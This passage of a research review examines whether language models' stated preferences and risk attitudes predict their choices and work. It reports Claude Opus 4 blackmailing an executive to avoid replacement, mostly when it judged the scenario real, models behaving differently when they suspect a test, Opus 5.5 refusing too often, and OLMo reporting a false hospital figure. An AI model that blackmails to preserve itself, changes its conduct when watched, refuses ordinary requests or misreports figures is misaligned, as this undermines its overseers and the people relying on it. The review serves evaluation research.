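The researchers also replaced the abstract gambles with 13 short scenarios. Some concern people, such as a drought-stricken region choosing between two crops. Others concern an AI system's own computing power, energy supply or user ratings. The researchers present this as a test of whether risk attitudes carry over from hypothetical choices to realistic ones. But "realistic" here means more detailed, and they say they are agnostic about whether the models treat any of the decisions as having actual consequences.

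In most scenarios, most models picked the option with the higher average. The main exception was a teachers' pension fund choosing between a guaranteed return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all strongly cautious about it. When they chose the guaranteed return, they mentioned the fund's duty to retirees and the harm of a shortfall in their explanations.

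Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the 13 scenarios, most of all in one about its own autonomy. In one run, it could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. It chose the 14 and explained that it does not value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averages 45 and chose whichever option had the higher average.

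Opus 5.5, a later version, refused too often to be compared with the others. It declined every choice about its own tokens, even when the tokens had no use. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the prompt described the sure option first. The researchers suspect it was reacting to the wording.

Such descriptions seem to affect newer models' choices less than older models'. The researchers repeated the token game and the scenarios with an older model from each of seven families. Adding a recipient, a consequence or a story changed the older models' choices in 65 of 131 usable cases, compared with 43 of 141 for their successors. In a sample of choices that followed the averages, the share in which the model's reasoning never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The older models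 could also work out the averages, but they more often chose against them because of the story. If this continues, describing a stake as real may affect future models less, however they interpret the description.

### Removing the payment from the prompt

Standard instructions in economics experiments tell participants how they will be paid, and researchers often copy these instructions into prompts for models. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 published experiments on models. Four described a payment scheme, six did not, and two did so for only some tasks. The researchers then tested whether describing payment matters.

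Four models divided 100 points between two assets in each of 25 rounds. Each asset had an even chance of paying out, and the returns changed every round. In a second set of tasks, each model divided the points between itself and a stranger.

The researchers measured how consistent the models' choices were, not how cautious or generous, using a score devised by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a chooser takes bundle A when B is cheaper, and in another round takes B when A is cheaper. No fixed set of preferences can explain both choices. The score reflects how much of the budget would have to be ignored to remove such contradictions. A score of 1 means there are none, and 0.95 means the chooser wasted about 5% of the budget.

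In the risk tasks, GPT-4o scored 1.000 when the prompt said that one round would determine its payoff. Removing the payment lowered its score by 0.004, a statistically significant but tiny drop. For comparison, replacing free answers with a list of options lowered the scores of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, by 0.100 and 0.078.

The test of payment has two weaknesses. In the risk tasks, the version without payment also changed the model's goal, from finding solutions that "maximize your payoff" to ones "that you like most", so the 0.004 could come from either change. The consistency score also can't detect the effect that Holt and Laury found. A model scores 1 if it always puts every point into the asset with the higher return, taking as much risk as it can for the highest average. It also scores 1 if it always divides the points so that both assets would pay the same, taking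 no risk. A model could therefore switch from one strategy to the other when the payment is removed and still score 1.

Wang, Yao and colleagues also multiplied the payoffs in the prompt by 10, 100 and 1,000. Qwen's score in the risk tasks fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802. Average scores in comparable experiments with people range from 0.881 to 0.980, so at the highest stakes Qwen was less consistent than a typical group of people. The higher stakes seem unlikely to explain this, because multiplying every return by 1,000 gives no reason to make contradictory choices. A small model may handle larger numbers less well.

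The researchers suspect that hypothetical payments matter little to models, which may have no utility function of their own for payments to affect. They still recommend including the payment scheme so that the prompts match the instructions given to people. This is sensible for comparisons, but it should not be taken as a way to make a model's choices real.

### A response to the stake or an imitation of people

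A model that becomes more cautious when tokens buy GPU cores may be giving weight to the cores, or it may be imitating the caution that people show, or recommend, when something valuable is at risk. Outside the experiment, a model that gives weight to the stake should be more cautious about things that matter to it, and should stop being cautious once it learns that the stake is imaginary. A model that imitates people should be cautious about whatever people are careful about, whether or not anything is at stake.

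For money, the evidence favours the explanation that models imitate human caution. When the tokens belonged to a person, the prompt asked the model to estimate what that person would prefer, so a cautious choice was partly a prediction that the person would be cautious. The pension scenario made three otherwise neutral models cautious, and they could draw on plenty of written advice about prudent investing. The researchers suggest that the greater caution at higher sums could also reflect human patterns in the training data, or later training that makes models more careful as the consequences grow.

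Imitation is a weaker explanation for choices about GPU cores and steering, since people have written little about gambling with either. But Opus 5's choices do not look like self-interest. With cores at stake, its certainty equivalent was about 8.6 tokens whether the cores were its own or another AI's. A model that wanted more hardware for itself would presumably treat the two differently. With steering at stake, it was slightly more cautious for itself, at about 8.0 against 8.3.

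Another, simpler explanation requires neither belief nor imitation. If tokens have no use, it makes sense to maximise their average number. If they stand for hardware, the first few extra cores may help more than the last few, so a sure 9 tokens can be worth more than an even chance of 20 or none. A model could reason this way even about a stake it knew to be fictional. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate caution from diminishing returns.

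A better test would copy Holt and Laury's full design by varying both the size of the stake and whether the prompt calls it real. People become more cautious as stakes grow mainly when the payoff is real. If a model's caution grew equally in both versions, it would not be responding to the word "real". If its caution grew only in the real version, the result would still be ambiguous, because Holt and Laury's finding is probably in the model's training data. Researchers would do better to use a stake that they can deliver and that has no human precedent, and to check whether the model believes they will deliver it.

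### When a model says that a situation is real

Safety researchers worry that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and they have some evidence on how a model's beliefs about its situation affect its choices. In 2025, Anthropic reported an invented scenario in which its Claude Opus 4 model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

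This gap is much larger than any in the token game, but the researchers did not control which runs the model took to be real. The model made that judgment and chose its action in the same chain of reasoning, so something else in that reasoning may have influenced both. The results therefore show a correlation but are weaker evidence that believing the stakes were real changed the choice.

What a model says is also an imperfect guide to what it has registered. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it examined represent tests and ordinary use differently somewhere in their internal processing. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used a language model to search transcripts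 for signs that a model suspected a test. When the researchers checked the results by hand, every positive for a model other than Claude was a false alarm or ambiguous. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it.

Even with a reliable measure of belief, the comparison would not exactly match the economists'. In a survey about juicers, "hypothetical" means that nobody pays. A model that concludes it is in a test may infer that nothing will happen, but also that someone is judging its answer. It could therefore behave better in tests for the same reason that people are more polite when they know they are being watched. Researchers could separate the two inferences by varying them independently. For example, a novelist who asks what an AI character would do makes clear that the situation is imaginary without suggesting that anyone is grading the answer.

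## Whether a model's stated ranking predicts what it does when it must carry out the choice

A model can doubt that it will get the GPU cores a prompt promises. Such doubt matters much less when the model picks a task and then has to do it, because the task takes up the rest of its reply. Some researchers have let models choose tasks this way. Others have collected a model's ranking of outcomes and checked whether it predicts the advice the model gives, the requests it refuses or how well it does its tasks.

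### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first experiment, each model chose 900 times between the shorter and the longer version of a job. Three jobs were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, joke meanings for acronyms, and metaphors).

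A model that always took the shorter version might just be avoiding long replies. To rule this out, the researchers compared tedious and creative jobs that needed about the same amount of text. Most models still took the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, a pattern they call tedium aversion. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, more capable models showed stronger tedium aversion (a correlation of 0.83). Among the nine that never reason before answering, the correlation was 0.58 and could be due to chance.

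In the second experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, in categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They created 20 more by having models write about anything they liked, then working backwards to a question that could have prompted each essay. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the others. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The researchers estimated that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

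The third experiment used 720 pairs of professional tasks from GDPval. Models favoured scientific and technical work and avoided real estate, though they agreed with each other less than they had about the questions.

Many choices depended on the order of the options. Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first of two equally attractive GDPval tasks about 257 times as often as the second. Models that didn't reason had an average bias on these tasks equivalent to picking the favoured position about 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues statistically removed the bias from their rankings. A person about to spend a day on one of two jobs would presumably read both descriptions, but the bias suggests that having to do the work did not make these models choose carefully.

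### Whether the work costs a model anything

Wang and colleagues argue that the choice has real consequences for the models because they must do the chosen task, and that the models know this. They are right that what happens next depends on the choice, which is one of Smith's conditions for a reward. But it is much less clear that a longer task is a worse outcome for a model.

Someone who spends an hour alphabetising gets tired and loses time she could have spent on something else. A model uses more computation to sort 160 words than 80, but the researchers pay for it (about $800 for the whole study). As far as anyone knows, the model doesn't get tired or give up anything else it would have done. Wang and colleagues use the number of tokens as a stand-in for effort, and acknowledge that it may not capture a model's exertion, if it has any.

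Their own results suggest that models do not avoid tasks just because they require more tokens. Among the models that always reason, the more capable ones were more willing to take the longer creative job. More capable models also tended to write longer essays when they could write anything, although that trend narrowly missed statistical significance. If these models do avoid some tasks, the reason must be the kind of work, not the amount of text. People also avoid some tasks but willingly do others that take just as long.

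However, tedious jobs also differ from creative ones, such as writing a metaphor, because they have wrong answers. A list of 160 temperature conversions has many chances for a mistake, and the prompt told models not to show any working. If training rewards correct answers, a model could choose the shorter list because it is more likely to get it right, even if tedium has no effect on its choice. Researchers could check this by measuring each model's error rate at each length.

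The study also lacks a hypothetical condition, like the group that only imagines buying the juicer. If researchers offered the same choices but told the model it wouldn't have to carry out the one it picked, any change in the answers would be the closest thing yet to hypothetical bias in a model. Wang and colleagues had no human participants, so they can't tell whether models avoid tedium more than people do.

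In the GDPval experiment, the consequence was also partly imaginary, because an undisclosed limit cut the work off at 300 tokens. The rest of the task could affect the model's choice only through what the model expected, much like the choice of the students who believed that a mouse would get a shock.

### Advice and refusals follow the ranking

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated rankings with their later behavior. They tested five leading models from two unnamed companies. They asked each model which it preferred in every pairing of 72 possible donation recipients, and had it rank 36 of them directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

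In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models tended to recommend the one they had ranked higher, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. These are far higher than the correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and their behaviour, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and far more alike than an intention and an action. The donation prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to offer their own tastes as advice.

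Still, when a chatbot gives advice, what it says is also what it does. A user who asks for a recommendation could get one that reflects a ranking she has never seen, though it may not change what she does. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people donated £25.80 on average after advice from a language model, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 after no advice. These differences could be due to chance. The comparison also covers only how much people gave, while a model's ranking would matter most for whom they gave it to.

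Models often refused to give donation advice, and they refused more when they had ranked the recipients low. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get an answer, up to 100. The correlation between a recipient's place in the ranking and the number of attempts was between 0.57 and 0.83. Because a refusal actually leaves the user without help, this is some of the best evidence that a model's ranking predicts what it does.

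Training may teach a model both to rank a politically contentious group low and to stay out of arguments about it, so dislike of the recipient may not be why the model refuses. The reasons models gave fit this explanation. Three of the five models cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals about the quarter of recipients they ranked lowest, and in 1% to 2% of refusals about the quarter they ranked highest.

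### Better prizes don't produce better work

Slama and colleagues then tested whether models work harder for recipients they prefer. They gave the models 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win a donation for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they had ranked the recipient higher, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. The effects were tiny. One model's accuracy was 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred.

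Longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking challenges, showed no effect, but these tests could not have detected an effect as small as the one on the reading questions. For the hacking tasks, each model made 400 attempts for its five favourite recipients and 400 for its five least favourite. If it succeeded about 80% of the time, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 8 percentage points or more.

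*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports a more focused test on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Each model chose between two outcomes of the same type, where an outcome might be saving 60 giant pandas or adopting a particular tax policy. Zhou and Ackerman estimated rankings from some of these choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. Some of those were easy to predict, since every model would rather save 1,000 people than one. But the rankings also predicted 92% of the choices between policies, which had no quantities to compare.

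The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

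The judges called more than half of the 8,400 comparisons a tie. Among the rest, the entry written for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time, where 50% would mean the prize made no difference. The table lists this result with those of the researchers' other tests.

| What the first prompt had and the second lacked | Share of wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked prize instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
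| A highly ranked prize instead of care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| A plea to make the greatest possible effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful cause as the prize instead of no stated prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Without the last three rows, the first would be hard to interpret, because the judges might have been unable to tell good work from mediocre work, or the models might already have been writing as well as they could. The plea for effort rules out both explanations, since the judges clearly preferred the entries it produced. It also changed the entries in ways that don't depend on the judges' taste. The reports on technical failures, for example, were about 66 words longer when the prompt urged effort, but less than 2 words longer when it offered a preferred prize.

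The harmful causes also test whether models ignore what the prompt says about the prize. Entries written for a harmful cause were worse, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so the sentence about the sponsor could affect the writing. This control is weaker than the plea for effort, because safety training may make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions harm, even if the model doesn't weigh the outcome.

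Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether larger differences in ranking had larger effects, and found no reliable trend. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not change this. They conclude that the preferences they measured do not act as incentives. The evidence supports this well for these models and tasks, at least as a claim that any effect is small. They left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

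The work was real but the prizes existed only in the prompt, so the study is in one respect the reverse of Wang and colleagues'. A model might reasonably doubt that a sponsor would save 1,000 lives because of a good translation. A plea for effort directly asks for better work, so it doesn't depend on the model believing anything.

Holding the task fixed avoids a problem with Wang and colleagues' design. In a LessWrong discussion, *do llms have desires*, one of the researchers argues that a model reporting how much it would like a task may be predicting how well it would do it. That would also explain why models prefer short lists of conversions. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, both versions of the prompt ask for the same essay, so the model's ability to write it can't explain a difference in the results.

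*Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, reports that how long models persist at a multi-step task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the donation. Persistence may respond to preferences more than quality does, since a model can give up on a long task but will almost always finish a short essay. The question is therefore less settled for long tasks than for short pieces of writing.

### Decisions that contradict a model's own account

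A model can also describe how it makes decisions, and researchers can check whether its decisions fit the description. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* does this for medical diagnosis. Four model versions received information about patients with possible heart disease, diabetes, fever or infant crying. For each patient, the model gave a probability of illness and, in a separate conversation, decided whether to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

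The researchers assumed that a model picks the option with the lowest expected penalty, apart from some random error. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring, and the probability of illness is 20%. If the penalty for a missed case is 10, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for ruling out illness and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing it, so the best choice is to defer. If the penalty for a missed case is only 2, the expected penalty for ruling out illness falls to 0.4, and that becomes the best choice. The researchers could estimate each model's penalties from many such decisions.

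When the researchers asked for these costs directly, the models tended to exaggerate how much more a missed case mattered. The models' stated costs correctly predicted only 24% to 58% of their decisions, depending on the model, while random guessing among three options would be right about a third of the time. Costs estimated from the decisions predicted 61% to 82%, but they had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. That advantage can't explain why GPT-5's stated costs, when it reasoned very little, predicted its decisions less accurately than random guessing would.

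The models' decisions became more consistent when the researchers put each model's own probability estimate in the prompt. Newly estimated costs then predicted 85% to 100% of the decisions. Some of the inconsistency therefore seems to arise because models don't reliably use their own probability estimates when deciding.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in games. The researchers estimated models' preferences from separate questions and used them to predict choices in the last round, when players no longer need to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money a model would end up with.

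Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested whether models act on their own moral judgement. In one of his 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital that will receive a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes. The true average is 38, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including hers. In one prompt, he asked the model whether it would be right for Dana to report 38 minutes, report 29 or ask for an extension. In another, he told the model that it was Dana and asked it to choose. OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when told that it was Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

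Across the scenarios that passed a screening based on its own actions, OLMo took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five. It did so less often in versions of the same scenarios without the bonus or other pressure. This comparison matters because the model could reason before giving its judgement but had to answer with a single letter when it acted. Reasoning about the stakes before acting moved its choices back towards its judgement, so part of the gap comes from acting without reasoning first.

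Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a similar gap, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 7B or GPT-OSS-20B. Tulu 3 and Meta's model share a base model and differ only in their later training, so the gap must depend on that training. This is strong evidence that not every model inherits a say-do gap from human text. Reblitz-Richardson also ordered each model to take the wrong action, to confirm that the test would detect it.

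However, both the diagnoses and Dana's report are scenario choices. Reblitz-Richardson cites a study by Strakhov, who lists Claude as a co-author, in which models acted by calling a software tool. Of 351 choices, 47.6% differed from the model's own view of the same dilemma. But the researchers recorded each choice only once, so randomness may account for many of the differences.

### What people would do in the same tests

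The research discussed so far gives no human figure comparable to the results of Zhou and Ackerman's test. To get one, researchers would have to ask people to rank outcomes, have them write essays for a high-ranked or low-ranked one, and compare the essays blind. The payment experiments measured how much money people gave up, and the shock experiment measured how much they kept, but neither measured how hard people worked.

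People would probably work somewhat better for causes they rank higher, though the effect might be smaller than one would guess. A professional translator may sincerely believe that saving 1,000 strangers matters more than saving one, and still translate a page equally well for either cause. She can judge one outcome better without wanting it enough to work harder. The same could be true of a model, so the absence of an effect doesn't by itself make models unlike people.

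The closest human result is Webb and Sheeran's finding that treatments which strengthened people's intentions changed their behaviour by 0.36 standard deviations. If the quality of both sets of entries follows a bell curve with the same spread, a win rate of 51.2% corresponds to a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations on roughly the same scale, the top of its interval to 0.13, and the win rate for the plea for effort to about 1.0. Leaving out the ties makes all three look larger than they are. Prizes therefore affected the models much less than strengthened intentions affected people. The comparison is limited because people's intentions were about the behaviour being measured, such as exercising, while the models' rankings of things like pandas and tax policies had nothing to do with writing essays.

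*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* raises a related objection to studies that use personality questionnaires: broad traits predict particular acts only weakly, even in people. Questions about a specific intention predict them much better. Zhou and Ackerman did not ask the models whether they would write a better essay for a preferred prize. A model that answered no would have predicted its own behavior correctly, and its ranking would not conflict with its work.

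The other studies also lack a human figure. Doctors could have stated how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm and then diagnosed the same patients, but none did. The nearest human number to OLMo's one in five may be the 32% of Epley and Dunning's students who said they would vote and then didn't. OLMo seems more consistent by this comparison, but events could keep a student from voting, while OLMo only had to name a letter.
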